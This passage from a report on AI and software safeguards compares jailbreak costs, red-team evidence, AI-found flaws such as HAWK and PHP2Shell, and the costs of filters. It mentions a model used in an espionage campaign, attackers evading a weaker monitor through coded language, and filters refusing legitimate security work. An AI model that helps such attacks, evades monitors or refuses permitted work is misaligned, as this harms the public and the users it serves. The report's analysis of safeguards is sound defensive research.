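10,000 × $0.50 − $20,000 = −$15,000

If AI cuts the second cost to $500, the attack on the obscure program makes $4,500, although the program is no weaker than before.

Honest researchers also avoided obscure programs, because large projects may pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a serious flaw, while small ones often have nobody to report it to. Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model flagged 54, and they confirmed flaws in 19, including three high-severity flaws. The run cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw, excluding the time people spent checking. They thought this was still too expensive for criminals. Only one developer replied when they reported the flaws.

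AI can also raise the profit per exploit. Ransomware typically locks every victim's files and demands payment, because working out what each victim would pay most to protect takes too long. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could work this out from half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company.

The first search was for passwords. A conventional search tool found just over 300, with a precision just below 70%, so nearly a third of its hits were wrong. A language model found over 600, with a precision above 95%. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. Assuming that sorting out the false hits cost nothing, the model was better value if a password was worth more than $0.40.

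The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. No other model they tried did this reliably. Running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $13 per employee.

The paper's view of what models can do is now out of date. Carlini and colleagues wrote that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software and would probably give states little help. Four months later, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the hands-on work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited flaws on its own in almost every piece of software it was given. Carlini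 and colleagues had expected AI to matter first for software with few users, but it already matters for software that nearly everyone uses.

### HAWK and two years of expert review

Cryptographers invite attacks on their designs before anyone relies on them. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers and entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years and reached the third, so it counts as tested by the standard this report applies to AI safeguards.

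HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The scheme starts with a simple grid and publishes a disguised version of it. To recover the secret key, an attacker must work out how the two grids match. A symmetry of the grid, meaning a transformation that maps it onto itself, can make this easier if the symmetry isn't trivial.

Several people had looked for such a shortcut. In 2024 one team found a symmetry that broke an assumption behind HAWK, and the designers amended the assumption. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then proved in *HAWK* that another suitable symmetry would speed up key recovery enough to halve the number of security bits. They didn't have one, and took their work as a reason to trust the amended assumption.

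Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. One Anthropic researcher, trained in theoretical computer science but not an expert on lattices, supervised several copies of the model and mostly helped manage the project. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another found a way to make it work. The process took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The last step of the attack used van Gent and Pulles's own method to recover the key.

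*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the estimates for the two larger versions in the table. The estimate for HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers provided as a challenge, comes from Anthropic's announcement.

| Version | Estimated cost of an attack before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
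| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack halves the dimension of the lattice problem that an attacker has to solve, which Anthropic describes as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The exponent in the number of steps required fell by 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. Breaking HAWK-512 would still take about ten million years on a machine performing 10^18 steps a second. For HAWK-256, The Hacker News reports an expected time of about three hours and 42 minutes to recover the key on one 96-core server.

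Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew HAWK from the competition soon after the attack became public in late July.

They were impressed, but thought the last step was the easier part. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent believes only one small step was missing, and a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. This makes the AI's achievement look smaller. It also makes the earlier review look less thorough, because HAWK had advanced to the third round even though experts had come within a step of a serious attack.

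The review had lasted two years, but that doesn't show how many people worked on the problem or how hard. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptographer's blog, notes that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and says that too few people have analysed problems of this kind. The 60 hours are also a poor measure of effort, because several copies of the model worked at once. The $100,000 is a better one, since it would employ a junior researcher for perhaps a year, which is not much for a scheme that might have become a national standard. Testing only shows that a safeguard holds against the effort people have spent on it, and money can now buy effort that used to depend on a few specialists' spare time.

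Anthropic spent about the same amount attacking AES, one of the most studied ciphers in the world, which protects much of the internet's traffic. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its kind 200 to 800 times faster, but only against a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and the attack remains completely impractical. It did much better against LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of chosen messages. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full versions of both ciphers remain unbroken. The results are consistent with heavily studied designs having fewer easily found flaws left, though the ciphers also differ in design.

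### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP is behind about 70% of websites, but it received little expert attention. In 2024 it had its first outside security audit in several years. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before PHP's worst emergency in years, describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time.

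The 2024 audit had already found one of the two flaws that caused it. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the security team couldn't agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software or creating new problems. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to break into a server, which made a fix seem less urgent, and work stalled repeatedly.

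On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported the flaws and showed that an attacker could use them to run code on a server. OpenAI and two other security companies found the same flaws in their own audits. Researchers with AI tools had now found a way to exploit the 2024 flaw, which had been there all along.

The team spent ten weeks preparing a coordinated release, but secrecy broke down near the end. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. Chainguard, a company given the fix in advance, released it more than six hours early, which let attackers study it while most owners were still waiting. Someone had apparently learned of the flaws even sooner. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's report of an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the release. When the fixes came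 out on 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

The mass break-ins that many people feared did not follow. The next day, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A researcher's decoy servers then recorded the first confirmed successful attack. Late in the month, SC Media UK's headline was still *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

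Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls. The security company Dream, which uncovered what appears to be the same campaign, counts 25 servers and believes the attackers had help from AI.

The repairs also took more than one attempt. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP fixed seven more critical problems on 19 November, one of them an incomplete October fix. Four days later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reported another flaw that reopened the October attack route. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

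It is hard to say how much the rush to patch contributed to the quiet outcome, because the flaws were also difficult to exploit. According to one explanation that Tsai passes on, the attack works on a dedicated test machine, but other visitors' requests disrupt it on a busy website. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote in late October that none of the public exploits he knew of seemed to work, and that defenders had been lucky so far.

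### Why cheaper discovery has not meant mass break-ins

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and in both cases they found the weakness in time to act. Anthropic's attack on HAWK came before anyone had deployed the scheme. The PHP team worked with Cloudflare and similar companies so that those companies could block known attacks from the day of the release, even on sites whose owners hadn't updated.

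But defenders also have to get the fix to everyone. The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations package before most owners can install it. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, says in Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that anyone can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before. Once a fix is published, attackers may therefore exploit the flaw before slow owners install it. Ptacek has the same worry about devices that have to be updated in person.

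Layered protection can make a single flaw less useful. Code that gets in through PHP has only the permissions of the PHP process, so the attackers in Dream's report needed a second exploit, against the operating system, to take full control, and they had one. A friend of Ptacek's at a large software company believes that such layers will keep exploits difficult even when flaws are easy to find. Ptacek replies that an agent will treat each layer as another instance of the same problem.

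Who is right may depend on what the attacker can observe. Suppose that a system has four layers, each of which gives way to one attempt in 100. An attacker who can see each layer fail, and keep that success while working on the next, needs on average

4 × 100 = 400 attempts

An attacker who learns only whether all four failed together needs about

100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 100,000,000 attempts

With agents, an attacker can easily make 400 attempts, but 100 million may still be too many. An attacker with a private copy of the software can usually observe every layer.

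Finding a flaw also doesn't guarantee a profit. The attack on HAWK is worthless to a thief because nobody uses HAWK. The Enron experiment suggests that AI will make it easier to work out what stolen data is worth, but a bank thief still needs money mules, even with a better model.

### AI safeguards as targets for cheap attackers

Filters, monitors and watermark detectors are software too, and automation is already making some of them cheaper to attack. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's filters cost $330.

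The assistants that small companies run have something in common with the browser extensions in Carlini and colleagues' experiment. Each has few users, and an expert has little reason to examine it. The model in that experiment checked each extension for

$270 ÷ 200 = $1.35

If an agent could probe a company's assistant at a similar price, an attacker wouldn't have to decide whether the furniture chain was worth an afternoon's work. The agent could try thousands of companies and report the few whose assistants could issue refunds or reveal customers' addresses. The chain's filter might then face its first serious attack even though no one had chosen the chain as a target.

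Unlike the PHP team, AI companies can see who is probing a hosted model and can update its filters for every user at once. Neither advantage helps much with watermarks on pictures already in circulation or with models that people have downloaded.

Some AI safeguards also help protect other software. A jailbreak that defeated Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, for example, could make other software easier to attack. Ptacek expected Chinese open-weight models to match the leading models' skill at finding flaws within about nine months. If he is right, the owners of neglected software have less than a year to find and fix its flaws before attackers can use a comparable model with no filter, even if nobody breaks the filters on the leading models.

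## How to tell a tested safeguard from an untested one

The owner of a neglected program can usually say that nothing has gone wrong so far, and the furniture chain could say the same about its filter. How strongly this suggests that a safeguard works depends on how hard anyone has tried to defeat it.

### What a clean record is worth

Let p be the chance, before anyone looks at the record, that a safeguard is weak. Let q be the chance that the attacks so far would have broken it if it were weak. Assuming that a strong safeguard would have survived those attacks, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a safeguard with no breaches is weak:

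P(weak | no breach) = p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safeguard is weak. If nobody has attacked it, the chance stays at 50%, whether the safeguard has been in use for a week or ten years. If it has survived a few half-hearted attempts that had a 10% chance of breaking a weak safeguard, the chance that it is weak falls to about 47%. If it has survived attacks that had a 90% chance of breaking a weak safeguard, that chance falls to about 9%.

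A modest but competent attack is enough to make q large, because q concerns only weak safeguards. The furniture chain could hire a specialist for a few days to find out whether its filter is weak, but it would learn much less about whether the filter could stop an intelligence service.

Assuming a 50% chance that an AI safeguard is weak before testing may be generous, given that Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve of the defences they attacked. If that chance is 90%, a safeguard that survives attacks with a 90% chance of breaking a weak one still has a 47% chance of being weak.

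The formula also assumes that the owner would know about a breach. If the owner notices a successful attack only with probability r, then qr replaces q. With p at 0.5, q at 0.9 and r at 0.5, the chance of weakness after a clean record is about 35% instead of 9%. With r at 0.1 it is about 48%, so the owner has learned almost nothing from the attacks. For some safeguards r is probably very low. Google's detector gives the same result for a picture whose watermark someone has removed as for one that never had a watermark. A spy who has found a way past a filter has good reason to keep it secret.

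### Security claims that nobody can refute

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because security is partly about the future. For example, he used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This doesn't refute the claim that someone will guess it, because that could still happen tomorrow.

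It follows that two common kinds of claim behave very differently:

- "This measure is sufficient for security." A single successful attack on a system that has the measure refutes it.
- "This measure is necessary for security." To refute it, someone would have to find a secure system without the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure.

People can therefore find reasons to add a defence when they see new attacks, but nothing they observe can give them a reason to drop one. Herley thinks this is how password advice became impossible to follow. Someone with 100 accounts and a different random 40-bit password for each would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 places of π.

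Even the claim that a measure merely improves security is often impossible to disprove. If people who use the measure suffer as much harm as people who don't, its defenders can reply that the main defence hasn't failed yet, just as passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks. Or they can say that attackers are using an easier route for now. Either reply may be true, but if no result would count against the measure, experience doesn't support the claim that it helps.

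Herley's remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. He warns against conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because one can always say that the attacker was not motivated enough. The warning applies to critics of AI safeguards as well as to their makers. No test could disprove a critic's claim that "a determined attacker would get through", but a company can check whether "a specialist with ordinary paid access would get through within a week".

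Failed attacks never prove a safeguard secure, but they can make weakness much less likely, so the argument is consistent with the probability calculation. Herley considers probabilistic methods very useful when they assume realistic limits on attackers. The argument also doesn't show that testing is pointless or that untestable measures are useless, and Herley explicitly denies the second claim.

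Mathematical proof doesn't remove the problem, because every security proof starts from assumptions about the attacker. If a designer underestimates what attackers can do, a successful attack will expose the mistake, as happened with HAWK. But nothing will ever expose an overestimate, and users may put up with an unnecessary defence indefinitely.

### Questions to ask of any test

A developer's statement that it has red-teamed a system could describe an afternoon's work or a year's. Eight questions narrow it down:

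- Who attacked? An office worker trying famous jailbreaks tells us little about what a specialist could do.
- What did they know? Attackers who understood MELON's design beat it more often than attackers who didn't.
- How long did each of them try? The 3,000 hours in Anthropic's first bounty come to about 16 hours per person, so the total says little about what one specialist could do in a year.
- What could they earn, compared with what a real attacker stands to gain? A $15,000 prize is small beside the value of copying a leading model.
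- Could they adapt, or did they run a fixed list of old attacks?
- What counted as success?
- Who published the result, and would they have published a bad one?
- Has the system changed since?

Organizations define a successful jailbreak differently, even when they use the same terms. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. A technique that worked on eight questions out of ten would meet that standard but would have failed in Anthropic's first bounty, which required success on all ten. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a common rating system. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easily someone could deploy them.

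Testers usually use another language model to judge whether each answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that an attack may fool the judge as well as the target, so that a successful attack is recorded as a failure. They also point out that a defence will get a perfect score if it blocks every answer the judge would call unsafe, however many harmful answers both of them miss.

In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people reviewed samples of the automatic grader's decisions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader had missed 21 of the 85 answers that people judged to be successes for the attacker, about a quarter. Such misses are harder to measure for models that do better, because the samples tend to contain fewer successful attacks. The samples for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained none, so they could not be used to estimate how many the grader would miss.

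Changes to the system can make a good test out of date. Rando and colleagues complain that companies update their models without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell which version a result describes. In June 2026 a blog post was headlined *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, and in July FAR.AI reported finding no universal jailbreak of the same model. The two reports could both be true, because a jailbreak need not be universal and Anthropic had added a classifier in the meantime.

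### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute often measures a safeguard by how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison, the times were 10 minutes and more than seven hours. Xander Davies, whose team does this work, calls the time taken a "pretty rough metric" in the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the topic. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A company can therefore truthfully report that a model is robust while people are posting its offensive answers online. The time also varied among recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. The institute also found that some forbidden requests needed no jailbreak, even on a subject that the developer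 had tried to protect.

The times also don't measure danger directly. The UK AI Security Institute notes that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. It also expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack.

The institute's R² of 0.097 corresponds to a weak positive correlation (about 0.31) between a model's resistance to attack and its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who can communicate with the model in an unusual language or code that the weaker model monitoring it can't interpret.

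The time needed to jailbreak a system mostly shows how long it takes to find an attack, and later attackers can skip most of that work once someone shares the attack. The 10-minute break was quick because the attack was already public. If someone had published the technique that took seven hours to find, and the developer hadn't fixed the system, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes.

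### Why human hours do not limit automated attacks

Tests by human experts don't establish the minimum time a machine would need to break a safeguard. If an expert succeeds in seven hours, an attack takes seven hours at most. Even 3,000 hours of failed attempts by experts show only that similar people working the same way are unlikely to succeed quickly.

The institute's automated attack on Anthropic's filters used some 660,000 queries. A person who typed one query a minute would need

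660,000 ÷ 60 = 11,000 hours

or more than five years of full-time work. No red team would try this by hand, so a human test can't reveal whether it would succeed. A program can send the queries in parallel, and its owner pays for computing instead of salaries. Sometimes the comparison goes the other way, as it did when human competitors beat Nasr and colleagues' automated search. A developer that wants to know about both kinds of attacker has to test with both.

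The automated attack strategy that evaluators choose can also make a monitor look more reliable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute published a case study of this in November 2026.

### Prices in dollars

Measuring cost in dollars allows a comparison between human and automated attackers. FAR.AI tested four leading models with a toolkit that recombined the building blocks of known jailbreaks, and it sent them several hundred thousand prompts in all. It published these estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) at the end of July:

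| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably over $14,000 |

Some building blocks of the successful attacks were in public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI thinks anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 were weak by almost any definition. Results like FAR.AI's are the most useful kind for a customer because they name the models and come from running the same attacks on each. The UK institute's report doesn't say which system was broken in 10 minutes.

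Dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found can understate what an attacker would have to spend. Suppose a tester spends $3,000 and finds 300 jailbreaks, an average of $10 each. If all 300 are small variations on one trick that cost $2,000 to discover, an attacker who needs only one jailbreak will have to spend about $2,000. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost of finding the first one.

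The $14,000 estimate is based on FAR.AI's own tools. FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks and found that, for some models, human expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. A more inventive attacker might break Fable 5 for much less, so FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as a floor and does not certify any model as secure.

A bounty also puts a price on a safeguard, but the amount on offer exaggerates how much effort it buys. Suppose that the prize is $20,000, and that a specialist who values their time at $100 an hour thinks they have a one in ten chance of winning. Their expected gain is $2,000, which justifies 20 hours of work. To persuade the same person to spend 1,000 hours at the same odds, the company would have to offer

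(1,000 × $100) ÷ 0.1 = $1,000,000

Some people will work for less, but an unclaimed $20,000 prize does not mean that a break would cost $20,000. Someone might also have found a jailbreak and left the prize unclaimed because they had a buyer for the jailbreak.

### Developers' scores and public rankings

Most published figures are percentages that are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that FAR.AI couldn't break. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI counted refusals by the model itself, while FAR.AI's attacks also had to get past the classifiers around it. A reader who saw only one of these results would misjudge either the model or the whole system.

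OpenAI says it retests Astra against every jailbreak found in earlier rounds and also attacks it with its latest automated red-teamers. The retest is a static test, useful for checking whether old vulnerabilities have returned, but only the new attacks can reveal others.

Outside rankings now cover many more models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, using attacks from its public competitions. For chemical weapons, the chance in November 2026 was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another ranking that rewards models for refusing harmful requests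 and answering harmless ones. One of its five components checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. Such a test can quickly identify the weakest models, but it can't show how the best ones would hold up against uncommon techniques.

Independent testing also has limits. The UK institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, so a company with something to hide could presumably decline. FAR.AI and Gray Swan publish results for individual models, but they can test only what developers release or choose to show them.

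### What laws and company frameworks require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to attack one's own system. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. It sets no minimum hours for the testing and no rate of pay for the attackers. It also doesn't apply to the furniture chain, which only bought a filter.

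California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and state how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer could comply by reporting that outsiders took no part. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework without attempting any jailbreaks, so the audits will not necessarily test the safeguards.

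Companies also set binding rules for themselves. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which meant that the model needed stronger safeguards before release. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. The rule did constrain OpenAI, since the delay presumably cost it money, but OpenAI also wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

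FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that governments could adopt when they buy AI systems. It lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. At least one developer already uses each defence it calls for, so a model that fails is behind its peers. Passing shows that a model withstood the listed attacks, but the list is public and developers will be able to prepare for it.

### The seven cases compared

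Of the seven cases, the filters have the most complete record, which covers testing hours, prizes and failures, though most of it comes from their developer. The monitors have faced the best-funded attackers, but only those who were caught are on record. The questions fit robots.txt least well, because a crawler's operator doesn't have to do anything to defeat it.

| Case | Who attacked, and what they knew | Effort and reward | Could they adapt? | What counted as success | Who published the results | Changes since |
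|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published defences | Researchers, often with full knowledge of the design; competitors with none | Up to 800 queries per task; $20,000 in competition prizes | Yes | The agent obeyed a planted instruction, or the model gave a harmful answer | The attackers | Newer defences do better, but their designers ran many of the tests |
| Agents reading untrusted text | Researchers and a few criminals | Mostly crude attempts; little proven profit | Yes, but criminals seldom bothered | The agent leaked data, paid or ran code | Security companies, researchers and one victim | Cline removed its bot; agents are becoming more capable |
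| Filters on dangerous questions | Paid outsiders and government experts | Over 3,000 hours in the first bounty, with up to $15,000 on offer | Yes | Detailed answers to a whole list of questions | Mostly Anthropic | Several new versions |
| Image watermarks | Academics without the detector, and a hobbyist | Half a second of computing per image in the fastest attack | Hardly needed to | Google's detector found no mark | The attackers; Google's figures cover ordinary edits | Newer image models, but old pictures keep their old marks |
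| robots.txt | Crawler operators, who can read every rule | None | Yes, by changing the crawler's name | Fetching a forbidden page, though operators dispute some cases | Mostly TollBit, which sells access to pages | More sites add real barriers |
| Usage policies and monitoring | Rival companies, spies and criminals, who learn when they lose an account | Over 151 million exchanges in three months in the largest case | Yes, by replacing banned accounts | Misuse that the monitor missed, which nobody can count | The companies that run the monitors | Tighter checks after each large case |
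| Neglected software and cryptography | Researchers using AI, then hackers | $1.35 per browser extension; about $100,000 for HAWK | Yes | A confirmed flaw or a faster way to recover a key | Researchers and AI companies | Repeated PHP fixes; HAWK withdrawn |

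## Whether a weak safeguard that nobody attacks is worth keeping

Suppose the furniture chain pays for a test, and the specialist gets past its filter in an afternoon. As far as the chain knows, no customer has ever tried to get past it. The chain can buy a better filter, remove this one or leave it in place. Leaving it in place costs the least. The argument for doing so is also stronger than it sounds.

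### The case for keeping it

The argument has four premises:

1. Most users are not attackers.
2. Small obstacles stop much of the casual misuse.
3. Nobody can afford a perfect defence.
4. Protection should match the value of what it protects.

If all four hold, a cheap filter on a low-value assistant is worth having even though a specialist can beat it.

Some of the best evidence for the first two premises comes from outside AI. From early 2021, Pornhub showed a warning to anyone in the UK whose search terms suggested that they wanted sexual images of children. A year later it added a chatbot that directed them to an anonymous support service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that more than 99.8% of sessions never triggered the warning, and that searches for the illegal material fell over the period. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the charity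 that runs the support service, reports that a single warning ended such searches in 82% of the sessions that triggered it. Searches rose again when the chatbot was off for a month.

Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the warning appeared, so they couldn't compare searches with and without it. Some people who saw one warning might have stopped anyway, and a small group carried on regardless. The warning also told people that what they wanted was illegal, which probably deters more than a chatbot's polite refusal. Still, the results suggest that an obstacle can reduce misuse even if it is easy to get around. In AI, robots.txt still keeps some crawlers away, although any crawler can easily ignore it.

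The third premise is a reply to people who think a defender must block every attack. Herley points out that on this view, doing almost everything is no better than doing nothing, so nearly every individual measure is worthless and nobody can sensibly choose between them. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor argues that defenders win when an attack costs the attacker more than it earns, and he rejects the popular maxim that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders need to be perfect. So isolating a program from the rest of the system, or storing passwords in a form less useful to a thief, makes sense even though neither removes a flaw. Monitoring even reverses the maxim, because a single mistake can give the attacker away.

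In the fourth premise, "value" has to mean what a successful attack would destroy, which Herley's inequality leaves out.

### Reliance and overconfidence

A weak filter does harm when people take risks because they have it, which Schulhoff thinks is common. He describes a typical sale, admitting that the details are somewhat speculative. A security company attacks a customer's chatbot with automated tools, shows the alarmed customer the chatbot's responses, and offers a filter that it claims will catch almost everything. The attack was bound to succeed, since automated tools can break any current model, and the filter will break too. Schulhoff concludes that such filters don't protect their buyers and probably make them overconfident.

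He also denies that filters discourage attackers, citing his live competitions, where filters sometimes slowed people down but did not put them off. However, people who enter a hacking competition have already decided to attack. They resemble the small group who ignored Pornhub's warning, and their persistence is weak evidence about whether a bored customer would give up after one refusal.

Schulhoff doesn't measure overconfidence, but Gaynor, who is much more sympathetic to imperfect defences, also worries about it. He notes that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass, and says they should red-team them instead of guessing. He warns that a company that plans for amateurs will fare badly if Russian military intelligence attacks it. His economic argument therefore supports keeping a weak filter only when the owner knows roughly how weak it is.

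An invented example shows what a mistake can cost. Suppose that a company puts the chance of serious misuse of a new model at 5% a year, and would not release it at that risk. It adds a filter that it believes will stop 99% of the danger, which brings the estimate down to 0.05%, and releases the model. The filter in fact stops half, so the true risk is

5% × 0.5 = 2.5%

The filter halves the risk of releasing the model, from 5% to 2.5%. But the company would not have released the model without the filter, so adding it raised the risk from zero to 2.5%.

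Anthropic relied on its filters when it released Fable 5 to the public, and says it accepted more false alarms so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. Those filters had been through thousands of hours of attacks. A shop that lets its assistant issue refunds because it has bought a filter is also relying on that filter, usually with no testing.

### The cost to honest users

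Filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to refuse penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work, although these are everyday jobs for people who protect software. The company says it will block this work until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate. The classifier it added after Amazon's report increased the amount of ordinary coding that gets flagged.

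A low rate of false alarms can still be expensive when nearly everyone is honest. Suppose that the furniture chain's assistant has a million conversations a year. Suppose also that 0.15% of them are attempts at misuse, that the filter stops 80% of these, and that each would have cost the chain $1. The filter saves

1,000,000 × 0.0015 × 0.8 × $1 = $1,200

Suppose that the filter wrongly blocks 0.38% of honest conversations, the extra refusal rate that Anthropic measured for an early version of its filters. That is about 3,800 customers, or roughly three for every attempt at misuse that the filter stops. If one in 100 of them gives up on an order that would have earned the chain $50, the chain loses about $1,900. That is more than the filter saves, even before counting what the chain pays for it. So the premise that most users are not attackers can also be a reason to remove a filter.

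### Failing everywhere at once

When 5,000 shops use the same filter for their assistants, an attacker who defeats it once can use the method against all of them. Suppose that developing the attack costs $2,000 and each shop is worth $3 to the attacker. The attack would then bring in $15,000, although it would lose money against any one shop. An owner who considers only their own shop can therefore underestimate the risk.

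Safeguards at companies that share no filter can also fail together, because the companies' models have similar weaknesses. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of security flaws that affect many companies, warned in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* that the same two techniques worked on several AI services. Anyone who planned to switch to a second service if the first one's safeguards failed might have found that both services' safeguards had failed on the same day.

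### Whether researchers should break it in public

Publishing a way past a safeguard that nobody is attacking may lead people to start attacking it, because publication removes most of the upfront cost. In the earlier watermark example, that cost fell from $2,000 to $50. Anthropic's draft severity scale reflects this by giving a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public, whereas one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

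Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, reply that a flaw is a vulnerability whether or not anyone has published an attack on it. Keeping quiet doesn't stop a malicious person from finding it, and publication teaches other designers what to avoid. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, gives an example of how little silence may achieve. He found a way to copy part of a ChatGPT model, told OpenAI, and published after the company had fixed the problem. A week later, someone who had independently discovered the same attack published it too.

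*Blind Compliance*, a 2026 paper on jailbreaks that manipulate a model through an assigned persona, makes a different argument for publishing. It reasons that jailbreaks already circulate freely among enthusiasts but few outsiders study them, so the paper would probably help security researchers more than attackers. That is persuasive for a technique that attackers already share, but much less so for a safeguard that nobody attacks, because nobody already knows the method.

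Javier Rando, who helped break Glaze, argues for restraint on other grounds. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, he complains that researchers compete for slightly higher success rates against models that everyone knows how to break. He objects that such papers teach little, not that they are dangerous. He still wants researchers to break defences that someone claims are robust, and to look for weaknesses in new kinds of system. Some colleagues replied that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, and that even minor papers help build a community that may later achieve more. Schulhoff goes further than Rando and calls attack research outside the leading labs almost entirely useless.

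By Rando's standard, breaking the furniture chain's filter would not merit a paper, because the chain has made no claims about it. But if the vendor advertises that the filter stops 99% of attacks, testing that claim would be useful to every buyer.

### Coordinated disclosure

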